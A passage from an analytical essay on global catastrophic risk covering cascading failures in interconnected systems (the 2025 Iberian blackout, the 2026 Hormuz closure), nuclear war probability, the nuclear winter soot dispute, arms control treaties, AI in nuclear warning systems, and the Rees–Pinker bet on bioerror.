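Buterin also makes a large concession to central control. If legal liability for harm proved too weak against dangerous AI, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He considers this only a stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what requires a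 supercomputer today, but it would give three central bodies the power to shut down most of the world's advanced computing.

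## Whether interconnection makes societies more fragile

Rees thinks modern societies are too closely connected for a collapse to stay local. He fears systemic risk, in which a whole network fails because of the links between its parts. But links also allow a country with a bad harvest to buy grain abroad, and a grid short of power to import some from a neighbouring grid. Whether the links do more harm or good depends largely on the size of the shock and how quickly people can repair the damage.

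### How damage spreads

A system usually becomes less reliable as it comes to depend on more things. The risk researcher David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, illustrates this with farming. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour if one of these failed. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers. If a farm needs N inputs, and each independently has a chance F of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is

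1 − (1 − F)^N

With F at 1%, this is about 3% for three inputs and 18% for twenty.

Backups help a great deal if they are independent. If the farm has two suppliers for each of its twenty inputs, and runs short only when both suppliers of an input fail, the chance falls from 18% to 0.2%. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory, carmakers who thought they had this kind of protection for metallic paint discovered that all their paint suppliers bought pigment from that factory. If two suppliers share a factory that has a 1% chance of closing, the chance of losing both is at least 1%, a hundred times higher than if each had its own.

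The tsunami hit all the paint suppliers through one fault, whereas in a cascade each failure causes the next. Software can also fail through a shared fault. Most servers run Linux and most desktop computers run Windows, so a single bug can affect millions of unconnected machines. Competition between makers may not prevent this, because different products can share a weakness. The Spectre vulnerabilities affected processors of different designs because they all used the same technique for guessing which instructions would come next.

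Cascades and shared faults need different defences. A switch that cuts a failing grid off from its neighbours can stop a cascade, but it does nothing about a flaw every grid already has. The best protection against a shared flaw is variety, such as a backup that runs different software from the main system, though engineers usually prefer a single design because it is easier to maintain.

People can also suspect a shared fault where there is none, because unrelated failures sometimes happen close together. If large outages happened independently and once a week on average, a week with five or more would occur about once every five years.

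A failure passes down a supply chain when it lasts longer than the next firm's stock. A factory with three days of parts can keep running through a two-day interruption, but one with three hours of parts will stop, and its customers may stop too. Holding stock costs money, so firms keep little of it. Manheim adds that a firm can lose no more than its own business, however much its failure damages others, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for society.

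Panic can spread damage to places that the original failure would not have reached. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and may cause the failure they feared. Governments that ban food exports because they fear a shortage can also help cause one, since a ban raises prices for everyone else and gives other exporters a reason to impose their own.

### Two networks that need each other

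Two networks that depend on each other can be much more fragile than either would be alone. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues showed this with a mathematical model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), published in *Nature* the following year. In their example, the power stations in a grid depend on a computer network for control, and that network depends on the stations for electricity.

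In the model, each power station is paired with one computer, and each depends on the other. Each station is also linked at random to an average of k other stations, and each computer to an average of k other computers. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it belongs to the one large connected cluster in its own network.

If some of the stations fail at random, their computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers then fail and take down their own stations, which breaks up the power grid further. Failures pass back and forth between the grid and the computers until no more follow or nothing is left.

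A single network keeps a large working cluster as long as the surviving share of its stations, p, is greater than 1/k. The reason is fairly intuitive: a cluster can keep spreading only if each surviving station has, on average, more than one surviving neighbour, so k × p has to be greater than 1. For two coupled networks, Buldyrev and colleagues found that p has to be greater than about 2.455/k. With k = 4, the thresholds are

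one network: p = 1/4 = 0.25

two coupled networks: p = 2.455/4 ≈ 0.61

A single network therefore collapses only after losing 75% of its stations, but two coupled networks collapse after losing about 39%. The equations for k = 4 also give the share of stations still working once the failures stop spreading.

| Stations knocked out at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two coupled networks |
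|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | almost none |
| 70% | 9% | almost none |

When 35% of the stations fail at the start, further rounds of failures reduce the working share from 65% to 59%, 51%, 48% and 47%, and it settles at 46%. When 40% fail at the start, the failures never stop. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) likewise describes single networks breaking up gradually and interdependent ones abruptly. An operator could therefore see a coupled system survive several serious failures and have little warning that a slightly bigger one would destroy it.

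Links within a network make it stronger because they provide more ways around a break. If the average number of links per station within each network (k) rises from 4 to 8, the two coupled networks can withstand the loss of 69% of their stations instead of 39%. The harm comes from the dependence between the networks. A single network copes better with random failures if it has a few very well-connected hubs, but in a coupled system a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner, so the same uneven design makes the system more fragile.

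The model is much simpler than a real power grid. In it, links and failures are random, every station has exactly one partner and no backup, and nobody repairs anything. Real stations may have emergency generators or manual controls, and a small area that loses contact with the main grid can sometimes keep supplying its own power. Real grids also fail in ways the model leaves out, for example when the voltage gets too high. The 39% is therefore not an estimate for any particular country, although the model shows that an abrupt collapse is possible without an enormous initial shock.

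### Links that absorb a shock

Links between banks can protect them, because when a bank can't repay what it borrowed from other banks, its lenders share the loss. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that dense links lead to fewer bank failures when shocks are small but more when shocks are large.

In a simplified example, ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10, and one of them loses 75. It absorbs 10 and fails, passing the other 65 on to its lenders. If it borrowed equally from the other nine banks, each loses about 7 and survives. If the banks form a ring, in which each has borrowed from only one other, the whole 65 falls on the next bank, which absorbs 10, fails and passes on 55. Seven banks fail before the eighth absorbs the last 5.

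If the first bank loses 120, it passes 110 of the loss on to its lenders. Split among nine banks, this is about 12 each, and all ten fail. If the banks were instead in two separate groups of five, only the five in the first bank's group would fail. But that group can absorb only 50 of the 120, so depositors and other outside creditors would lose 70, compared with 20 if all ten banks shared the loss.

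A planner who worries mainly about frequent small shocks should therefore want more links, while one who worries about a ruinous shock, as Rees does, should want some barriers between groups. But the result is about debts, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that networks of producers can behave differently. In some models of production, the danger of a deep recession depends on how unequal the firms' connections are, not on how many there are.

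The historical evidence about food is better. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson studied districts of colonial India between 1861 and 1930, while railways were spreading across the country. A year of poor rain could easily lead to famine in a district without a railway, but was much less likely to once the railway arrived, because merchants could bring in grain from places where it had rained.

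Trade feeds only those who can pay. Ireland exported food during the famine of the 1840s. A region that can rely on imports may be safer in an ordinary bad year, but it also has less reason to keep large food stores, so it may be worse off if trade stops.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the investigation page of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in the European system in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts found that no single fault had caused it.

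The problem was high voltage. Grid operators keep voltage down partly by using power stations and special equipment to absorb reactive power. In the half-hour before the blackout, the operators damped oscillations in the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants could not respond to the rise, and some conventional power stations gave less support than the rules required. Staff had to connect the absorbing equipment by hand. They had disconnected some of it during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of its capacity was in use.

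ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how the blackout in Spain and Portugal spread. At 12:32:57, plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts were lost in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 more in several provinces. Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic defences in Spain and Portugal cut off customers to save the rest of the grid, but this couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

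The first three losses add up to about 2,000 megawatts. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900, so the initial losses were less than 8% of the Spanish total. A fairly small disturbance cascaded into a blackout across two countries.

Yet the failure stopped almost at the border, because automatic switches disconnected lines to other countries. A small area of south-west France had a brief disruption, and the rest of Europe was not significantly affected. According to Power Peak Digest, operators had fully restored the Portuguese transmission system by 00:22 and the Spanish one by 04:00, less than 16 hours after the failure. They did this partly by starting small islands of supply and joining them up, which is impossible in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. Spain also drew power from France and Morocco over some of the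 lines that had disconnected, which made the recovery easier.

The blackout is weak evidence about Rees's fear that society could collapse within two or three days of losing electricity and the internet, because it ended within a day, before most hospitals and telephone networks had to cope with a long period without fuel deliveries. A week without power across a continent would have been a much more serious test.

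### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war in Iran has caused a slower and much longer disruption. After the fighting escalated at the end of February 2026, average traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell from 129 ships a day that month to 6 a day in March, according to UN figures reported by trans.info. UNCTAD, the UN's trade agency, estimates that about a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade normally goes through the strait. So does about 35% of seaborne crude oil. Radio Tamazuj's *Global commodity prices seen up 16% in 2026, stoking inflation* (2026) reports that the World Bank called the disruption the largest oil supply shock on record.

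Damage then spread between markets. Oil and gas became more expensive, which raised the cost of shipping and of making fertiliser. Investors pulled money out of developing countries, whose currencies fell and whose governments had to pay more to borrow. UNCTAD's *Hormuz disruption deepens global economic strain across trade, prices and finance* forecast that growth in world goods trade would slow from about 4.7% in 2025 to between 1.5% and 2.5% in 2026. Such a slowdown is costly, but trade would still grow.

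Food prices were slower to rise. In April the World Bank forecast a 24% rise in energy prices for the year, but its *When risks stack up* (2026) forecast a rise of only 2.5% for food commodities. The world had begun the year with ample grain. The Bank warned, however, that El Niño weather, export restrictions and demand for biofuel could all push food prices up at the same time. By July, crop prices had reached a three-year high. *Hormuz Closure And Black Sea Attacks Drive Crop Prices To Three-Year High* (Prior, 2026) attributes this to extreme weather and attacks in the Black Sea as well as the closure.

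Fertiliser is the clearest case of both damage and adjustment. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* reports that its fertiliser price index had risen by April to its highest level since October 2022, though the increases were far smaller than those of 2021 and 2022. By September the prices of urea and ammonia, the main nitrogen products, had fallen from their peaks. *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), from IFPRI, a food policy institute in Washington, found that nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels while the strait was still closed. Phosphate stayed scarce and expensive because producers could not get enough sulphur, an ingredient that few phosphate buyers would have thought about, much like the car companies' pigment.

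Shipping has not recovered. In April the World Bank assumed in its main forecast that traffic would be close to normal by October. Tanker traffic rose during negotiations in June (Revell 2026, *Oil tanker traffic through Strait of Hormuz hits highest level*) but fell again when large-scale fighting resumed in July. In September it was down to four vessels a day (Stephen N R 2026, *Oil crisis deepens*). At the end of October, eight months after the closure, Middle Eastern fertiliser exports were still down by 70% (Rahman 2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*).

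World averages also hide the countries in most danger. Sudan, which already had a hunger crisis, gets 54% of its fertiliser by sea from the Gulf, according to Inter Press Service's *Full Effects of Strait of Hormuz Disruption May Not Be Felt Until* (2026). In October a UN official warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless the United States and Iran agreed within weeks on a plan to let fertiliser through (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*, 2026). The worst effects could come later, because a farmer who can't afford fertiliser this season loses part of the next harvest.

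Governments can make such a shortage worse. Exporters restrict sales to protect their own farmers, while large importers such as India and Pakistan subsidise fertiliser, which gives their farmers less reason to cut back. Researchers writing on IFPRI's Food Security Portal thought these choices might determine whether urea peaked at 700 or 900 dollars a tonne. States could reduce this damage by agreeing on export rules in advance, even if they could not end the war.

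### From disruption to collapse

Neither Spain nor the world economy came close to civilisational collapse. Some researchers think a larger shock could cause one, and nuclear war is the obvious candidate. Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, examines this risk in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), a white paper commissioned by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. He argues that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could sharply raise food prices, disable water and power systems and cause economic shocks far beyond the blast zones. Governments would have to deal with all this while the war was overwhelming them.

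These effects would come on top of any nuclear winter. Ritchie therefore wants governments to strengthen resilience as well as prevent nuclear use.

The argument is worth taking seriously. The closure of one strait has disrupted energy, fertiliser and finance for most of a year, and a nuclear war could close many ports at once and kill the people who would do the repairs. As in the banking example, the loss might exceed what the system could absorb, and the links would then spread it.

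But this is reasoning from smaller disruptions, since nobody has seen a nuclear exchange between modern economies. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), an earlier NTI paper, reviewed research on the economic and financial effects of nuclear conflict and called for an urgent reassessment because economies have become much more interdependent. NTI describes these effects as underexplored. Ritchie's paper gives governments a reason to study how far the damage would spread, but they can't use it to estimate how likely a collapse would be.

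Manheim's argument is more general and doesn't depend on a war. His fragile world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's urn, because civilisation could collapse from the accumulated effects of useful inventions without ever drawing a black ball. Watching individuals for signs of malice would not help prevent this, so Manheim wants more investment in technologies that make systems resilient.

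The hypothesis depends on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that it fails if any of them is false. The first is that new technology will keep making at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, more efficient but less resilient. The second is that economic growth will not make resources so abundant that everyone can easily afford backups. The third is that some weaknesses will stay hidden until they cause a failure.

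Even then, fragile systems would not be enough for a collapse. People would also have to lose the ability to return to simpler methods, for example because the old machines and the workers who understood them had gone. Failures would have to be rare enough for systems to grow far more complex before one happened, and they would have to spread from system to system or come from a shared fault. Manheim concludes that moderate spending on safety can make the eventual failure bigger, because it makes failures rarer without eliminating them and people build more systems that depend on the weak point.

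All of this is plausible, and the paint and blackout cases support parts of it. Spain's grid had defences against familiar faults, but an unfamiliar one caused the blackout. However, Manheim's example of computer networks shows that engineers can make a complex system robust when they try. He also says that the risk in farming is probably not yet critical, and he gives no case of a modern society collapsing in this way.

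The word "indefinitely" also makes the hypothesis less useful to a planner. Given unlimited time, an event with even a very small constant risk becomes almost certain to happen. An annual risk of one in 10,000 amounts to only about 1% over a century and takes nearly 7,000 years to reach 50%. Manheim expects the risk to grow, but he doesn't estimate how fast.

The nearest real test of a long breakdown suggests that a society can survive one. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some people in Puerto Rico waited about eleven months for electricity, and the official estimate of deaths was nearly 3,000. The island's government and economy survived, with a great deal of help from the mainland. Such cases can't settle whether interconnection makes societies more fragile, mainly because in every modern disaster so far, most of the world has still been able to send food, fuel and engineers.

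There is therefore strong evidence that interconnection can turn a small failure into a large one, but no direct evidence that such a failure can bring down civilisation. For that to happen, repairs would have to take longer than stocks of food, fuel and medicine lasted, and in so many places at once that few could help the others. Governments could estimate how close they are to this by, for example, measuring how many days a city's water supply would run without the grid and comparing that with the time it would take to restart the grid without help from abroad.

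## Nuclear war: how likely it is and whether civilisation would survive

Nuclear war is the most obvious disaster that could leave few countries able to help the others. About 12,400 nuclear weapons exist, according to Global Issues' *LIVE* (2026). Rees, the longtermists and Pinker all take the danger seriously. How high it should rank among threats depends on how likely war is each year and how many people would survive it.

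### Cuba and the false alarm of 1983

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and invade. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade instead, and after thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

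Neither leader fully controlled events. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine to make it surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had lost contact with Moscow and didn't know whether war had begun. By one account, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though other accounts are less dramatic. The Americans didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

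The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites signalled one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so a war would have required further mistakes by his commanders.

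Both cases show that leaders can lose control of a crisis and that warning systems fail. It is much harder to get a probability from them, because:

annual chance of war = dangerous incidents per year × chance that an incident leads to war

If one serious incident happens every ten years and each has a one-in-ten chance of ending in war, the annual risk is 1%. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the annual risk is 0.1%. Historians can roughly count the incidents, although governments keep some of them secret. They can't measure how often incidents lead to war, because none has. A long list of near misses could mean that humanity has been very lucky, or that there are enough checks to catch most errors.

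The risk also probably varies from year to year. If the chance of war was one in three in 1962, the lower of the odds Kennedy reportedly gave, and zero in every other year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the average would still be about 0.5% a year.

### How a small annual risk adds up

If the annual risk is constant, the chance of at least one war in 75 years is:

at 1% a year: 1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 53%

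at 0.1% a year: 1 − 0.999^75 ≈ 7%

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is only weak evidence about which rate is closer to the truth. The chance of getting through those 77 years without one is 46% at the higher rate and 93% at the lower, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower by about two to one.

In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert said about 5% and the median superforecaster about 1%. If the risk is the same every year, these estimates imply about 0.24% and 0.05% a year, or about 17% and 3.5% over 75 years.

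Neither group's median is close to zero, though the two groups have different weaknesses. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, so their record is weak evidence of how well they can judge a rare event over two decades. The experts know more about arsenals and war plans, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to study it.

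The forecasts were also made before the war in Iran and before the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals ended. A speaker told a UN panel that the risk of nuclear use was higher than at any time "since the darkest days of the Cold War" (UN disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). The speaker gave no number, and the risk could have risen a lot and still be below 1% a year.

### From burning cities to famine

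Explosions would kill people within minutes, but most of the deaths in the worst forecasts come later and from hunger. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies set out the steps that would lead there:

1. Heat and blast start fires, which may merge into a firestorm if there is enough to burn.
2. The fires produce smoke containing black soot, which absorbs sunlight.
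3. Hot air carries the smoke upwards. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years.
4. The soot darkens and cools the land below, and rainfall changes.
5. Crops fail, and people starve if they can't get food from elsewhere.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues worked through the last two steps in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They assumed six amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere, the five smaller ones from wars between India and Pakistan and the largest from a war between the United States and Russia. They used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce, then calculated how many people would be without food at the end of the second year if international trade stopped and countries gave half of their animal feed to people.

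| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Direct deaths (millions) | Famine deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 | 5,341 |

The three cases with 250 warheads differ because the bombs are of different sizes.

In the smallest war, world food calorie production falls by only about 7%. The normal supply is around 2,900 calories per person per day, well above the roughly 1,900 that Xia and colleagues took as the minimum for survival. Most of the 255 million would therefore die because food did not reach them, and an agreement to keep trade open could save many of them. In the largest war, production falls by about 90%, and sharing the remaining food could not make up for the loss.

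The figures could be wrong in either direction. Xia and colleagues did not allow for much adaptation, such as hardier crops or food from factories. They also left out radioactive fallout, damage to the ozone layer and the loss of fuel, fertiliser and machinery.

### The dispute over soot

Xia and colleagues assumed an amount of soot and did not model the fires, so the famine they predict is only as likely as that amount of soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged that assumption in 2018. They simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty bombs of about the size dropped on Hiroshima. Earlier researchers had simulated the same war with five million tonnes of soot entering the upper atmosphere.

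When Reisner's team fed that amount into their climate model, they got much the same cooling as the earlier researchers. But their fire model produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of which stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. The cooling was then far smaller, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

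Robock and other critics replied that the Los Alamos team had based its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense Asian city, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes. The Los Alamos team defended its choices.

In 2020, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, tested how much the amount of fuel mattered. With 10 kilograms of burned material per square metre of city, the soot soon washed out and did not affect the global climate. With 160 kilograms, and fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier simulations.

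Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the dispute to where the scientists work. University scientists have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. The laboratories benefit from a strategy in which nuclear weapons are usable. That interest is a good reason to check their assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The Livermore result also doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

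The National Academies committee concluded that gaps in knowledge prevent anyone from predicting precisely what a given nuclear war would do. It judged that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well, but know much less about how modern cities burn, what the smoke contains, how much of it rain removes and how people would react. These gaps compound from one step to the next. The committee did not take sides, ran no models of its own, left out fallout and did not estimate the effects of any particular war.

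Such errors build up quickly because the estimates are multiplied together. The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is the product of five quantities: the number of warheads, the area each burns, the fuel per unit of area, the share of fuel that becomes soot and the share of soot that rises high enough. If each could be anywhere from half to twice the best guess, the highest possible total is 2^10, or about a thousand, times the lowest. The errors would probably partly cancel, but a range of tenfold or more would not be surprising.

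The committee also thought that wars today would be far smaller than those studied in the 1980s. It proposed that researchers model four cases, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest has fewer than half the warheads in Xia and colleagues' worst case, so their figure of more than five billion famine deaths is for an extreme case. Their estimates for a few hundred warheads are more relevant to planning, but hold only if the soot rises.

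A UN panel may narrow the uncertainty. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, 21 independent experts are due to report to the General Assembly in 2027 on subjects including climate, radiation, farming and public health. The last comparable UN study appeared in 1988. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that 144 states, including China, voted for the panel in committee, while France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it and the United States abstained. The panel was therefore approved without the support of Russia and the United States, which have most of the world's warheads.

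### Collapse, but probably not extinction

None of these studies finds that a nuclear war would kill everyone. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, the war and the resulting famine kill about 5.7 billion people. They used population data for 2010, when nearly seven billion people were alive, so more than a billion would survive.

Before the panel had done its work, its co-deputy chair, Tomonaga, a doctor and atomic bomb survivor, told reporters he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. Brian Toon, who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, is more careful. The announcement of his lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), puts the possible death toll anywhere from zero to the whole population. It adds that hunger and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, "approaching the population of the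 planet".

Toon expects fallout to kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions, an enormous number but far short of the universal death that Russell and Einstein feared from it. Location would also help some people survive. Every war in the National Academies committee's scenarios takes place in the Northern Hemisphere, and Australia and New Zealand could probably still grow food.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters made estimates, argued about them in teams and then revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.07% chance that it would cause extinction. Experts on nuclear risk gave 8% and 0.55%. These numbers are guesses, but both groups thought a catastrophe far more likely than extinction. A war could still lead to extinction indirectly,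 through a permanent collapse of civilisation.

Collapse is much easier to imagine. Few governments could keep working while most of their people starved, and a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot would leave over a third of humanity without food. The smallest war in the table would kill about 4% of the world's population, roughly the same share as the 1918 influenza, which did not bring down civilisation. But the influenza left farms and ports intact, so the comparison is only mildly reassuring.

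### Treaties in force and treaties lost

The main agreements on nuclear weapons are in very different states.

| Treaty | Main rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear tests except underground | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Most members may not acquire nuclear weapons; all must pursue disarmament talks | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019 |
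| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | No nuclear tests at all | Never entered into force |
| New START (2010) | At most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for the United States and Russia | Expired in February 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Members may not have nuclear weapons | In force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

New START had been failing for years before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's expiry still left the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

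The six months passed without a new treaty. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and in August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). A Russian envoy, quoted on a state news site, accused the United States of preparing to put stored warheads back into service (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*), but he was not a neutral source. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

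On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence all three countries had endorsed in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, as another hopeful sign, that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep nuclear cuts before it will negotiate.

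The Non-Proliferation Treaty still binds its members, but they no longer agree on how to strengthen it. Their review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, since one has blocked agreement at each of the last three. The failure did not end members' obligations or the mandate of international inspectors.

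The loss of New START makes a war somewhat more dangerous, but the treaty's limits were too high to prevent a nuclear winter. Each side could keep 1,550 deployed warheads, and Xia and colleagues estimate that 500 would be enough to starve billions. The treaty was more valuable because it let each side count the other's weapons. Without that information, military planners tend to assume the worst. Both countries can also add stored warheads to existing missiles faster than they could build new ones.

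### Machines in the chain of command

More than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in Rome in July 2026. The gathering warned that combining the two is rapidly eroding human control over decisions about survival, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026). Governments have good reasons to avoid the obvious danger, an AI system that could launch missiles by itself. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

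Their agreement leaves room for AI in the earlier steps, such as interpreting satellite data and advising commanders. Suppose a real attack comes once in a thousand years, and a warning system never misses one but gives a false alarm every ten years. Then about 1% of its alarms are real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that rises to only about 9%. But officers who have hardly ever seen the system fail may trust an alarm far more than a 9% chance justifies. Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew the system was new and unreliable.

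Better software could also prevent a war by recognising when sunlight on clouds has triggered a false missile warning. AI's effect on the likelihood of war depends on whether commanders use it to check warnings or to act on them sooner. States could agree to keep a minimum time for human decisions, although each would find it hard to verify what the others' software did.

### What the evidence favours

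The evidence on nuclear war supports Rees better than his rivals. His argument requires a disaster that crosses borders and has more than a negligible chance of happening, and even the superforecasters' estimate of 1% by 2045 is high enough. His argument would hold even if Reisner were right about soot, because a war that killed tens of millions and closed major ports would be reason enough to plan.

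Longtermists have good reason to rank nuclear war low among possible causes of human extinction, though not among dangers to people alive today. The "long peace" Pinker describes, the absence of war between great powers since the mid-twentieth century, is only modest evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low.

Critics of central planning have a fair reason to trust food stores more than treaties, now that New START has lapsed. Food stores would be useful whichever side is right about soot, but only the nuclear-armed states can reduce the danger to cities.

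## Engineered pathogens: laboratory error and deliberate attack

Rees worries more about biology than about nuclear weapons, mainly because inspectors can count missiles but nobody can count the people who know how to alter a virus. He once bet money on the biological risk.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. The count would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and exclude deaths the disease caused only indirectly. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

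Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), he recalled that he had "fervently hoped to lose" their bet. Pinker was generally optimistic about human motives. He also argued that pessimists get too much credit because they sound responsible, and thought that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it.

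Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. Ridley counts about 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so Pinker wins if the virus jumped to humans from an animal, and Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which would count as bioerror. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, but both men thought the evidence too uncertain and agreed to wait.

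In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took the rule from a question on a forecasting site, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "No". Pinker therefore won, although by then both men leaned towards a laboratory leak. In *Betting men*, a letter that December, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning would not resolve the scientific question. The rule measured what agencies were willing to say, and most of the 11 had taken no position.

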